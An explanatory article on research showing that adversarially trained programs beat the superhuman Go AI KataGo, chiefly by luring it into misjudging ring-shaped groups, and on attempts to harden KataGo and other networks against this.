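# Adversarially Trained Go Programs and the New Adversaries That Beat Them

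## Go, KataGo and how a Go program judges a position

KataGo is a free program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In 2022, researchers trained a much weaker program solely to beat KataGo, and it won almost every game (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). It won mostly by getting KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and leave it open to capture. KataGo's developer and a team of outside researchers each retrained KataGo to resist this, but new opponents trained against the retrained versions beat those too (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024).

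The part of KataGo that misjudged the rings is a learned evaluator, a trained model whose output is a judgement of quality or truth. KataGo's evaluator estimates who is winning. Others grade written answers or decide whether an argument holds up, so the people who build them have some reason to care about what happened in Go. To understand it, a newcomer needs the rules of Go, which are short, and a rough idea of how KataGo picks its moves.

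### The rules of Go

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid, starting with Black. Stones never move once placed and leave the board only when captured. Go has several rule sets. KataGo trained on a slightly modified version of the one that John Tromp and Bill Taylor set out in ten short statements in *The game of Go*.

Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines, not diagonally, form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. When a player fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, one move from capture.

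Two white stones side by side in open space have six liberties: two above, two below and one at each end. If Black fills five of them over several turns while White plays elsewhere, the pair is in atari. If it is White's turn, White can play on the sixth point, making a group of three stones with up to three new liberties, which Black must also fill to capture the group. If it is Black's turn, Black plays on the sixth point and removes both white stones from the board.

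Bigger fights are often decided by the same counting. Suppose a black group and a white group have shut each other in. Each player fills the other's liberties, and whoever finishes first removes the enemy stones, which opens up space and usually rescues their own group. A player who miscounts such a race, or doesn't notice it, can lose a very large group in one move.

Some groups are safe from capture because they have eyes. An eye is an empty point, or a small pocket of empty points, that a group encloses. One single-point eye is not enough. If a black group has only one, White can fill all its outside liberties and then play in the eye. That last white stone has no liberties, but it also takes Black's last liberty. The opponent's stones are removed first, so the black group comes off the board and the white stone stays.

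The attack fails against a group with two separate eyes. A white stone played in either eye has no liberties and captures nothing, because the black group still has a liberty in the other eye. The rules would then remove the white stone, returning the board to its previous position. A separate rule forbids that repetition, so White cannot play in either eye.

Players call a group alive if it can secure two eyes, and dead if it cannot avoid capture, even while its stones are still on the board. Under KataGo's published rules, a group meets the strictest standard of safety, "pass-alive", if the opponent could not capture it even by making any number of moves in a row. A known algorithm can check this exactly, but few groups are that settled in the middle of a game. Whether an unsettled group will live depends on what both players do next, so players have to use judgement.

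The rule against repetition is called superko. It prevents two players from capturing and recapturing a single stone forever. The Tromp-Taylor rules use positional superko, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of stones. (A variant, situational superko, forbids the repeat only if the same player would also be next to move.) A player who has just lost a stone in such an exchange must play elsewhere before recapturing, ideally making a threat that the opponent has to answer.

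A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each player then gets one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point that connects, through other empty points, only to their own colour. White, who moves second, gets a bonus called komi, typically 7.5 points. If Black finishes with 184 of the board's 361 points and White with 177, komi raises White's score to 184.5 and White wins by half a point.

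Human players usually agree at the end of a game which stones are dead and remove them. Without such an agreement, a dead stone that nobody has captured still counts for its owner, and empty points that connect to both colours count for neither player.

### The network and its training

KataGo descends from AlphaGo Zero, which the AI company DeepMind used in 2017 to show that a program could reach superhuman strength without studying any human games. The method took a lot of computing power. DeepMind's main reported Go run for the successor program, AlphaZero, used the equivalent of one specialised chip running for 41 years. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo as a version that needed much less computing power. KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of DeepMind's program, after 19 days on about 27 Nvidia V100 chips, or roughly 513 GPU-days (a GPU-day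 is one day of computing on one such chip). Training has continued since then on volunteers' computers. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December 2023 network took about 33,500 GPU-days in total to train.

The network takes in a board position and some hand-designed extra information, such as which moves superko forbids. It has several sets of outputs, called heads. The policy head gives a probability for each possible next move. The value head gives the probability that the player whose turn it is will win.

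Both heads learn from self-play, in which the same network chooses the moves for both sides. KataGo starts out playing at random and saves the games as training data. The policy head learns to predict which moves a longer search (described below) favoured, and the value head learns to predict who won. For each saved position, the value head's penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the actual result. If it gave the eventual winner 90%, the penalty is about 0.1; if it gave 1%, about 4.6. Training adjusts the network's numbers to reduce these penalties. In Wu's original run, each new network had to win at least 100 of 200 test games against the current one before replacing it in self-play. The run produced about 4.2 million games.

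One win or loss at the end of a long game is weak evidence about any single position in it. To compensate, Wu had KataGo search only briefly on three quarters of the turns, so that it could finish more games and collect more results. Wu also added outputs trained to predict the final score and which player will own each point of the board at the end. If KataGo loses because it misread one corner, the result alone doesn't show where the mistake was, but the ownership prediction does, because its errors are concentrated in that corner.

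The value head relies on patterns that helped predict results in the games KataGo played against itself, not on a programmer's definition of a living group. This makes it a learned evaluator, unlike the count at the end of the game, which is a calculation. Nobody could replace it with an exact calculation, because Go has something like 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions. Its estimates are good where its training games taught it the right patterns, but they are not guaranteed to be good elsewhere.

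### How search corrects the network, and where it doesn't

KataGo usually runs a Monte Carlo tree search before choosing a move, rather than playing straight from the policy head. Each step of the search starts from the current board, follows a line of moves through positions already explored, and adds one new position at the end, which the network then evaluates. The number of positions examined this way before each move is called the number of visits. With a single visit there is in effect no search, and the policy head alone picks the move.

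At every branch on the way down, the search takes the move *c* with the highest value of

$$V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\textstyle\sum N}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here *V*(*c*) is the average estimate over the positions explored beneath that move, *P*(*c*) is the probability from the policy head, *N*(*c*) is the number of visits the move has had, and Σ*N* is the total number of visits to all the moves at that branch. The first term favours moves with high average estimates, while the second favours moves that the policy head rates highly and shrinks as a move receives more visits.

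Suppose 100 visits have gone through a branch. Move A has a policy probability of 0.6 and 80 visits, and the positions beneath it average 0.50. Move B has a probability of 0.05, 4 visits and an average of 0.40. A scores 0.50 + 0.08 = 0.58 and B scores 0.40 + 0.11 = 0.51, so the next visit goes to A. If the positions under A had averaged only 0.40, A would have scored 0.48 and the search would have visited B next. Roughly speaking, KataGo plays the move with the most visits when the visits run out.

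Search can correct a bad estimate. Suppose the value head rates a position highly even though a large group of KataGo's own stones is about to be captured. If the search plays out the capture, it reaches a board without those stones, which is much easier for the value head to evaluate. The low value there lowers the average, and KataGo chooses a different move while it can still avoid the capture.

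But this correction relies on the same network that made the mistake. If the capture lies far enough ahead, every position the search reaches still has the doomed group on the board, the value head misjudges all of them, and averaging their values doesn't remove the error. The policy head can also keep the search from finding the killing move. If it gives that move a probability of 0.001, the second term adds only about 0.01 for the move after 100 visits, even if the search has never tried it, so the search will probably keep choosing other moves. More visits make both problems less likely, by an amount that depends on the kind of mistake.

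### How strong KataGo is

In 2019 the first KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, a program that had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. Wang and colleagues judged that without search, KataGo's strongest network of mid-2022 was about as good as one of Europe's top 100 players, and that at 4,096 visits per move it was much stronger than the best humans. Tseng and colleagues judged the December 2023 network to be superhuman from 64 visits per move. Most of their main results against hardened networks come from games at 512 visits or more, so weak play in general can't explain the losses.

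In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one, but he had a two-stone handicap, which means that he played Black and had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. Nothing reported so far suggests that he used a trick. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), described the deciding game on 21 July as a quiet contest over territory and reported that KataGo had 20 seconds for each move.

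### Why Go looked like an easy case

Robustness means performing well against an opponent who is looking for weaknesses, not just on average. Neural networks had a poor record on this before anyone attacked KataGo. Image classifiers, for instance, could be very accurate on ordinary photographs and still fail on ones that an attacker had altered slightly. There were decent reasons to hope Go would be different.

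An attacker has fewer options against a Go program than against an image classifier, where they can adjust any pixel, or a chatbot, where they can type anything. A Go player has at most 361 points to choose from, plus the pass, and can't simply set up a convenient position, because KataGo makes every other move. KataGo was also well above human level, at a time when image and language models still struggled to match people on average.

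Go is also zero-sum, so whatever one player gains the other loses. In image classification, training against doctored pictures can somewhat reduce accuracy on normal ones. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go has no such fundamental trade-off. A move that is truly best stays sound however oddly the opponent plays, so getting better at Go and getting harder to exploit should, in the long run, be the same thing. Once the ring attack was public, hardening also had a clear target, because people could understand the attack and easily explain the defence to a novice.

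Self-play seemed to help too. A program that trains against itself faces an opponent that punishes its mistakes, so one would expect it to have already found and fixed the easy ones. Some idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by switching, and nobody can exploit a player who follows one. There is no such proof for real training runs, and Wang and colleagues point out that self-play can get stuck in cycles in games like rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Earlier research had suggested that such cycles become rare in games like Go as the players get stronger. Yet the program that beat KataGo in 2022 formed one, because it lost to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo.

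## How an opponent trained only to exploit KataGo first beat it

Strong humans tried to play good Go against KataGo and lost, so their games were a poor test of whether it still made mistakes that an opponent could exploit. Wang and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo. Researchers call a rule for choosing moves a policy, and a program like this an adversarial policy, or adversary. It learns to beat one particular opponent, called the victim, and may be hopeless against everyone else.

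### Measuring how exploitable a player is

In a zero-sum game each side can guarantee itself a certain average result, however well the other side plays. This is the game's minimax value. A best response to a victim is the strategy that does best against that victim in particular, and the victim's exploitability is whatever the best response earns above the minimax value:

$$\text{exploitability}(v) = \max_{a}\, u(a, v) - u^{*}$$

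Here *u*(*a*, *v*) is the average result of strategy *a* against victim *v*, and *u*\* is the minimax value.

In rock-paper-scissors, scored 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, the minimax value is 0. If a player throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always throws paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. The player's exploitability is therefore 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. A player who mixes all three equally has an exploitability of zero.

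If a win in Go counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players take each colour equally often, the minimax value is 0.5 by symmetry. If an adversary wins 97% of its games, the victim's exploitability is therefore at least 0.97 − 0.5 = 0.47.

A successful adversary gives only a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. Nobody can compute the best response in a game as large as Go, but it would do at least as well as any adversary that training finds. A failed training run doesn't give an upper bound, since a longer or cleverer run might have succeeded.

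Perfect play in Go is out of reach, so no one expected KataGo to be unexploitable. Wang and colleagues wanted to know how little computing power an attacker needed to find a weakness, so they considered their adversary's computing power as well as its win rate. Training another copy of KataGo for longer could also have produced a winning opponent, but it would have won by being better at Go. They also wanted their adversary to lose to players whom KataGo beats, which would suggest that it was using a specific weakness.

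Wang and colleagues describe precedents for this approach. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced it in *Adversarial Policies* (2020), using simulated robots that played well below human level. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Timbers, Bard and colleagues applied a very similar method to a private replica of DeepMind's AlphaZero. Their adversary won 90% of its Go games when the replica used no search and 65% when it used 800 visits per move. Wang and colleagues had trouble estimating the replica's strength. Their estimates range from the level of the world's top 300 players to slightly better than the best human, so it wasn't clear whether a program far above human level would lose the same way.

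### Training the adversary

The adversary could only place stones and pass, like any other player. Some attacks assume more control over the game. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) got KataGo to play badly at fewer than 50 visits by adding two moves to the game. In the altered record, KataGo had just chosen a poor move. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker who can dictate KataGo's moves could simply make it resign.

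The researchers could feed KataGo's network any position and read its outputs, but they didn't look at its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They call this grey-box access, and anyone who downloads KataGo has at least that much. They also kept the network frozen, so it didn't learn from its losses.

Apart from that, they reused most of KataGo's own training method, with changes to the games, the search and the order of opponents.

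The adversary trained by playing against the frozen KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from positions where it was the adversary's turn. Learning from KataGo's turns as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo. The adversary's small network started from random weights and needed about one forty-eighth as much arithmetic per position as KataGo's strongest network.

The bigger change was to how the search predicted the opponent's moves. KataGo's search predicts them with its own network, which is reasonable when the opponent is a copy of itself. An adversary that did the same would be predicting KataGo's replies with a network that plays completely differently. So on KataGo's turns in the search, the adversary sampled a reply from the probabilities in KataGo's policy head. On its own turns, it used the same kind of search formula as KataGo.

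The adversary's search can find traps that work against KataGo even if any competent player would avoid them, because it uses KataGo's policy head to predict replies. If the policy head gives the losing reply a 70% probability, the search follows that reply on about 70% of its visits to that position, so it values the trap according to how well it works against KataGo. An ordinary search would reject the same trap because it selects strong replies for the opponent.

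These simulated replies leave out KataGo's own search, so the adversary underestimates KataGo's strength when it does search. Wang and colleagues also tried a version that reran KataGo's search at each of its simulated turns. This models KataGo much better, but it multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. They got their main results with the version without this search, using 600 visits per move for the adversary.

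A random network playing KataGo would lose almost every game and learn only a little from the losses, through the score and ownership predictions. KataGo's developer has published networks from throughout its training, so the researchers started the adversary against an early, weak one. Once the adversary won more than half its games, they moved it to a later network. After it reached the strongest network, they could make the victim stronger still by giving it more visits.

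### The pass attack

The adversary from the first training run secured one corner and let KataGo take almost everything else. Then it put a few stones in KataGo's area, where a human would consider them dead, and passed. KataGo also passed, which ended the game, and the adversary won on points.

KataGo's version of the Tromp-Taylor rules automatically removes dead stones only if they would die whatever either player did next. The adversary's stray stones stayed on the board because they could have lived if KataGo had never answered them. Empty areas bordered by both these stones and KataGo's therefore counted for neither player, while the adversary's corner counted in full. KataGo could have captured the stray stones if it had played on, but it passed before doing so.

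This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games, or 99.9%, against KataGo's strongest network playing without search. It took 20.4 GPU-days to train, about 0.13% of the GPU time used to train that network.

Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games in detail. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and won the three in which it did not pass. After its last move in each game, its value head estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%. On average, KataGo predicted a win by about 135 points when it was one pass away from losing by about 86. The adversary's much smaller network predicted the results almost perfectly, so a network can learn to judge these positions. The researchers guess that KataGo had seen nothing like them in self-play.

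Some Go players objected that this was not a real weakness, because two humans would have agreed that the stray stones were dead and KataGo would have won. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, reply that KataGo has no built-in knowledge of how humans play, and that they used the rule set most common in its training. They had switched off the optional features that make KataGo pass more like a human, but it still lost under the rules it was set to play.

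However, the attack weakened quickly as KataGo searched more. With 8 visits per move, KataGo lost only 15% of its games to the adversary, and with 32 or more it lost none. The version of the adversary that reran KataGo's search won 88% of its games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16. KataGo without search was also an easy target. When it played Black, it lost 45% of its games to a simple script that placed stones at random around the edge of the board.

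The researchers then fixed the problem by hand. They let KataGo pass only when it had no legal moves outside territory that the opponent could never take. They also stopped it from playing inside that territory, because a player who can't pass may otherwise fill in their own eyes.

The pass adversary lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program. The repair hardly affected KataGo's ordinary strength. The repaired version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original when neither searched, and 461 of 1,000 when both searched with 2,048 visits.

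But the rule created a new weakness. Go has standoffs called seki, in which two groups share their last liberties and whoever moves first loses their stones. Both players should leave the position alone, which at the end of the game means passing. The repaired KataGo wasn't allowed to pass, so it played into the standoff and lost the group. In a side experiment, an adversary that started from an early KataGo network instead of random weights learned to set up these positions repeatedly. It beat the repaired KataGo this way but lost to the original.

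### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then repeated the method on the repaired program, using a 28-stage curriculum that started from a very early network. The first 11 stages went through KataGo's history up to its strongest network, and the rest increased that network's search from 2 visits per move to 131,072. The resulting adversary won by capturing ring-shaped groups instead of using the passing trick, and it beat KataGo with the passing rule on or off.

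| KataGo's visits per move | Passing rule | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | on | 1,048 | 100% |
| 1 (no search) | off | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | on | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | off | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | off | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | off | 50 | 72% |

The adversary did slightly better against the original program, with the rule off, than it did with the rule on. If it had been exploiting the rule's problem with seki, it should have done worse.

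The last two rows are imprecise because they come from only 50 games each. With 36 wins out of 50, the true rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 84%. Still, ten million visits is far more than anyone normally uses. It takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and the adversary had never trained against a victim using even a fiftieth as many. More search helped KataGo, but not enough to be a practical defence. The adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own, and searching beyond that didn't help it.

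This attack took far more computing power to find than the first one. Training the adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the computing power used to train the KataGo network it beat, but less than 2% as many games. Each game took a lot of computation late in the curriculum because the victim was searching very deeply. An earlier version of the adversary, trained for about 1,206 GPU-days, or 7.6% of KataGo's training, had already won 94% of its games against the repaired program at 4,096 visits. A company could easily supply this much computing power, but an attacker with one graphics card would struggle to. Once the attack has been found, a person can copy it without repeating the training.

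#### How one game goes

*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes how a game usually goes. The adversary first builds a small group in an area where KataGo is strong. KataGo surrounds the group, which is normally a good way to kill it, and the surrounding stones link into a closed ring. The adversary then starts placing stones around the outside of the ring.

KataGo's ring is now caught between the adversary's stones inside and outside it. KataGo has plenty of time to save it, for example by making two eyes, connecting it to a safe group or capturing the stones inside, and a reasonably good human would do so. But KataGo's network badly overrates the safety of rings, and its value head typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game. So KataGo plays elsewhere while the adversary fills the ring's liberties. The estimate often collapses just one move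 before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring. The adversary then fills the last liberty and captures the whole ring, which frees the stones trapped inside.

In one game on *Cyclic attack*, a page of game records on the same website, KataGo played White with 4,096 visits per move. The adversary captured 56 stones, lost 3, and won by 108.5 points after 373 moves. Under area scoring, each captured stone shifts the score by about two points, because its owner loses the point it stood on and the opponent usually gains it. The 56 stones were therefore worth about 112 points, more than the entire margin.

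The games that the adversary lost are just as lopsided. *Cyclic attack* includes defeats by 155.5 and 231.5 points at 4,096 visits, and one by 282.5 points at ten million. The adversary gives up most of the board for a chance to capture the ring, so it has little left if KataGo saves the ring. Although the adversary trained on boards of many sizes, it built rings and won games only on boards of 12×12 or larger.

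This was harder to find by chance than the passing trick. Wang and colleagues tried several simple scripts against the repaired program, including playing random moves, placing stones in a spiral around the edge and mirroring KataGo's moves. None worked well, even when KataGo didn't search.

### Amateurs beat the program that beats KataGo

Both adversaries lose to human amateurs. The researchers put the cyclic adversary on the online Go server KGS for a month, under the name Adversary0, so the public could play it. Other bots on the server lost to the ring attack, but novice humans beat the adversary.

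Those humans would lose to KataGo, so the results form a cycle, which game theorists call non-transitivity. Elo ratings, the usual measure of strength in Go and chess, can't fit this cycle because they give each player a single number and predict the result from the difference between two players' numbers. A rating high enough to explain the adversary's wins over KataGo would rank it as the strongest player in the world, although it is far weaker than that.

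The cycle also rules out the possibility that the researchers had simply found a more efficient way to train a strong Go program. The adversary had learned to exploit KataGo's weaknesses but knew very little about how to play Go well.

Some of what the adversaries learned was specific to particular versions of KataGo, so an adversary that beats a strong version won't necessarily beat every weaker one. As the pass adversary trained against the strongest network, its win rate against an older, weaker network fell to about 22%. The cyclic adversary that beat the strongest network also did well against a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not against a very early one.

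### Other programs and human players

Wang and colleagues also tried the cyclic adversary on two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without further training. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%).

These numbers are low, but the test was difficult. The adversary's search still used KataGo's network to predict the opponent's replies, and those predictions were now often wrong. Both opponents also searched deeply, using up to 40,000 visits per move for Leela Zero and 80,000 for ELF OpenGo. Even the best human players almost never beat such programs, so a few wins by an adversary that amateurs can beat are hard to explain unless both programs share KataGo's weakness to some degree.

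Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, provided better evidence. He studied the adversary's games until he could carry out the attack himself, without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games on KGS against JBXKata005, a highly ranked KataGo bot run by someone outside the team. He also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they had 100,000 visits per move. Unlike the adversary, Pelrine could adjust to an unfamiliar program's play, which may be why the attack transferred so much better when he used it.

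Pelrine, an amateur who knew about the rings, even won after giving KataGo nine handicap stones. Wang and colleagues note that a professional with nine stones would beat practically any opponent, human or machine. By comparison, Shin Jin-seo, the best player in the world, needed a two-stone start to beat KataGo by playing well in their July 2026 match. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) put that start at a lead of about 17 points before the first move. Shin's win in the second game made him the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, according to 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*.

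The attack is easy for people to use once they know about it, and other players have since used it on ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and Tencent's FineArt. David Wu, KataGo's developer, confirmed both the passing weakness and the ring weakness. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts had used it to practise and to analyse games, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before. One likely reason, according to Gleave and colleagues, is that large rings rarely come up in games between humans.

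By August 2026, Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, had said on a livestream that humans could now beat Go programs on a full-sized board. The blogger 念洲 (2026) quoted him on the Chinese portal NetEase. Ke said that players had found a bug and were not winning by real strength. He compared the program to a brilliant boy who has never met adult malice. Players pretend to be idiots, he said, and the program is fooled because it doesn't understand what they are doing.

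Ke gave most of the credit to Shibano Ryunosuke, a Japanese professional and programmer who studies these weaknesses and who, Ke said, can now give a program a nine-stone handicap. Ke also said that Jiang Weijie, another Chinese professional, had shown him a crushing win over a top-level program. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports Ke as saying that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the bug at the time.

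That last claim can't be checked, and the others are hard to check. Neither post includes a game record, and the quoted remarks never mention rings, although they do describe programs failing to notice that their stones are being stolen. According to 念洲, Shibano's wins came against older versions of FineArt and KataGo. KataGo's developer began training it against the ring attack in December 2022, so a win over an older version is little evidence of whether the training worked.

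## What KataGo gets wrong about ring-shaped groups

When KataGo's stones form a large ring around enemy stones, its network tends to rate the ring as safe even if the opponent can capture it. Its estimate of who is winning depends on which groups will live, so this mistake can make a lost game look like a certain win.

KataGo often stays more than 99% confident of winning until one move before it loses the ring. To see how the error develops over a game, Wang and colleagues scored KataGo's estimates at 4,096 visits per move with −log *p*, the penalty used in its training. In the games that the adversary won, KataGo's average penalty stayed well above its usual level in self-play for most of the game. It came back close to that level only 40 to 50 moves before the end. (Games go on for a while after the capture, until both players pass.)

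KataGo's estimate doesn't always collapse in a single drop. In one game the researchers picked at random, it swung wildly between moves 248 and 272, while the players fought over a ko, a point where each can keep recapturing a single stone. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less extreme.

KataGo is slow to detect a close race, and according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, it can also keep estimating a high chance of winning for many moves after it can no longer avoid losing.

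### Breaking the ring with one stone

If the ring itself causes the error, breaking the ring should change what happens inside the network. Wang and colleagues tested this with two positions that differed by a single stone, so that the group formed a closed ring in only one of them.

KataGo's network passes the board through a long stack of layers. In the version studied, each layer produces 256 maps of the board, called channels. Each channel has one number, or activation, for every point. The two positions produced fairly similar activations up to layer 25. At layer 26, a few channels differed sharply, but most did not.

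The researchers then gave the ring position to a later KataGo network, which had trained on positions from the cyclic attack. Its activations in those channels differed from the original network's in much the same way as the original's had changed when the researchers broke the ring, so those channels are probably involved in the error.

This correlation shows where the network treats a ring differently, but not what it computes there. A stronger test would change those channels directly and check whether the network then evaluated the ring correctly.

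### A count that never reaches the end

David Wu, KataGo's developer, gives the most specific explanation in *Ars Technica article about go*, a thread on the forum Life in 19x19, where he posts as lightvector. Wu already knew that Go networks misjudged rings. A couple of years earlier, he had tested ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, which other teams had trained independently, and both had serious trouble with them. In 2022, a program deliberately steered games towards such positions for the first time.

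Wu suggests, as a slight oversimplification, that the networks learn something like a walk along the group. The walk starts at any stone and goes in every direction, adding up eyes and liberties until it reaches the ends of the group. If the total is large enough, or larger than the totals for the neighbouring enemy groups, the network rates the group as alive. On a ring the walk never reaches an end, so it keeps going round and counts the same eyes and liberties two, three or four times.

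Suppose a black ring has 7 liberties and the white stones around it have 10. If both sides fill each other's liberties, White wins the race and captures the ring. A rule that goes round the ring twice counts 14 liberties for Black, so Black appears comfortably ahead and plays elsewhere.

Each layer of a network like KataGo's combines the numbers at neighbouring points, so a running total could spread along connected stones from layer to layer. In a ring-shaped group, the total could return to the point where it started.

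A rule like this would be hard to correct through training. Wu estimates that it works on more than 99.9% of positions in natural games. Small loops, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble. The rule often gives the right answer by luck even on a large ring, because many large rings are alive.

One reason is that rings can live in a way other groups can't. A false eye looks like an eye, but the stones around it aren't all connected to each other, so the opponent can threaten some of them and force their owner to fill it in. In a ring, those stones may be connected around the ring itself. Two false eyes can then keep the whole group alive, in a shape Go players call a two-headed dragon. So a network that rates a ring as safe for a bad reason will often be right.

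Wu's idea fits the evidence fairly well. It predicts that networks will overrate rings and that breaking the ring will remove the error. It also explains why separately trained programs share the mistake, since they all learned from games in which the shortcut nearly always worked.

One alternative explanation was that networks have trouble with liberties inside any group, whether or not it forms a ring. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, Wu replied that KataGo solves other life-and-death problems with interior liberties but fails consistently when there is a large ring.

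That is good evidence that rings matter, but weaker evidence for this particular counting rule. Some other shortcut could also fail on rings, and the comparison at layer 26 doesn't show a count going repeatedly around the ring. Wu allows for this when he says the networks learn "one wrong algorithm or another".

### Testing whether convolution is to blame

KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and Sai all use convolutional networks. A convolution computes the new values at each point from that point and its close neighbours, using the same formula everywhere on the board. Information about distant stones has to travel through many layers, which makes a local shortcut like Wu's easy to learn. The closed-source programs FineArt and Golaxy, which are also vulnerable, probably have similar designs.

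To test whether convolution was the cause, Tseng and colleagues replaced it with a vision transformer. Their network divides the board into patches of 2×2 points and uses attention, which lets every patch draw on every other patch in a single step. They kept KataGo's inputs, its output heads and most of its training method.

The researchers trained the transformer from scratch by self-play, starting with a 4-layer network. They used its games to start an 8-layer network, and then moved up to 16 layers. All the games came from transformers, so the final network couldn't have picked up the mistake about ring-shaped groups by copying a convolutional network. The researchers report 563 GPU-days of training, which is their estimate for an efficient run. The actual training took 1,247 GPU-days because they used slower, more precise arithmetic than necessary.

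The transformer learned more slowly than a convolutional network and was weaker for the same amount of computing per move. It was still very strong with enough search. At 32,768 visits its estimated Elo rating was 3,863, just under 3,877, the highest human rating ever reached on the site used for comparison. At 65,536 visits the estimate was 3,974.

A version of it also played 1,000 ranked games on KGS, where it peaked at ninth place. It won two of three games against professionals, beating Yilun Yang and splitting two games with Ryan Li. Li won the first with the Flying Dagger, a complicated opening that early versions of KataGo had also misplayed, and lost the second after agreeing to avoid that opening.

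The researchers first tried the original cyclic adversary, which had never trained against a transformer. It won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. As with Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, even a few wins by such a weak player suggest that the transformer shares KataGo's weakness. In the sample games on the project website's *Vision transformer* page, the adversary's four wins are by 86.5 to 130.5 points, and its four losses are by 261.5 to 337.5.

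They then trained the adversary further against the transformer. The retrained version won 78% of its games even when the transformer used 65,536 visits. It still won by capturing rings, though it favoured small groups inside them and very crowded boards. Pelrine also used a ring to beat the transformer at 65,536 visits, building the inside group in a shape from some of the original adversary's wins. This was the easiest of the attacks that Tseng and colleagues describe him carrying out by hand.

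The extra training for the attack would have taken about 409 GPU-days with efficient settings, or 73% of the compute used to train the transformer. Including the adversary's earlier training against KataGo, the total was more than four times the transformer's training compute. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how little compute someone would need to attack a transformer that had trained for as long as KataGo. But it shows that a Go network without a convolutional backbone can also misjudge rings.

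#### Stronger networks were more vulnerable

Tseng and colleagues also tested versions of the transformer saved throughout its training. The weakness appeared early, and overall the network became more vulnerable as it became stronger. The adversaries' win rates dropped whenever the researchers switched to a larger network, which started from random weights, but quickly rose again.

For comparison, they trained a 10-block convolutional network in the same way, and it followed the same pattern. It became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did, so transformers may be slightly more robust at a given strength. The adversary retrained against the transformer also did very well against the convolutional network, so it must have been exploiting something the two designs share.

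This trend is evidence against the hope that ordinary training would eventually remove the error. It doesn't necessarily mean that getting better at Go makes a network worse at judging rings. Both adversaries had learned to beat strong programs, and their attack needs an opponent that surrounds the bait as a strong program would. A beginner may escape by playing somewhere unexpected. An adversary trained against one of the early networks might have found other weaknesses.

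### A hybrid network does better on recorded rings

Architecture may still affect how serious the error is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), by Ju, Wu and colleagues at Academia Sinica in Taiwan, describes a network called ResTNet. It alternates convolutional blocks, which handle local patterns, with transformer blocks, which connect distant parts of the board.

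The mix of convolutional and transformer blocks in a network seems to affect how well it plays. On small 9×9 boards, a network made only of transformer blocks won 39.85% of its games against a set of KataGo networks, and one made only of convolutional blocks won 54.60%. The best hybrid, which repeated two convolutional blocks and one transformer block, won 60.80%.

For the full-sized board, they trained two 10-block networks, one hybrid and one purely convolutional. They tested both on 24 published games in which the original cyclic adversary had attacked KataGo. In one test, each network predicted who would end up owning the stones in the ring, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The average squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the hybrid.

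That is a large improvement, but 1.07 is still worse than the error of exactly 1 that a network would have if it always output 0, giving neither player the edge. The hybrid's average presumably mixes some good judgements with some badly wrong ones.

In the other test, each network played the original adversary from 24 positions in those games, with the ring already on the board. Each played 30 games from each position, 720 in total. The attack succeeded in 70.44% of games against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the hybrid. Ju and colleagues give a margin of error of about three percentage points for each figure, but that margin treats the 720 games as independent. Games from the same starting position have a lot in common, so the uncertainty about how the hybrid would handle other rings is larger.

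A test like this is weaker than one with a retrained adversary. The positions came from games against KataGo, played by an adversary that had learned to beat it. Another network could do well on those 24 rings and still misjudge slightly different ones. An adversary trained against the hybrid might find any rings the hybrid misjudges and steer games towards them.

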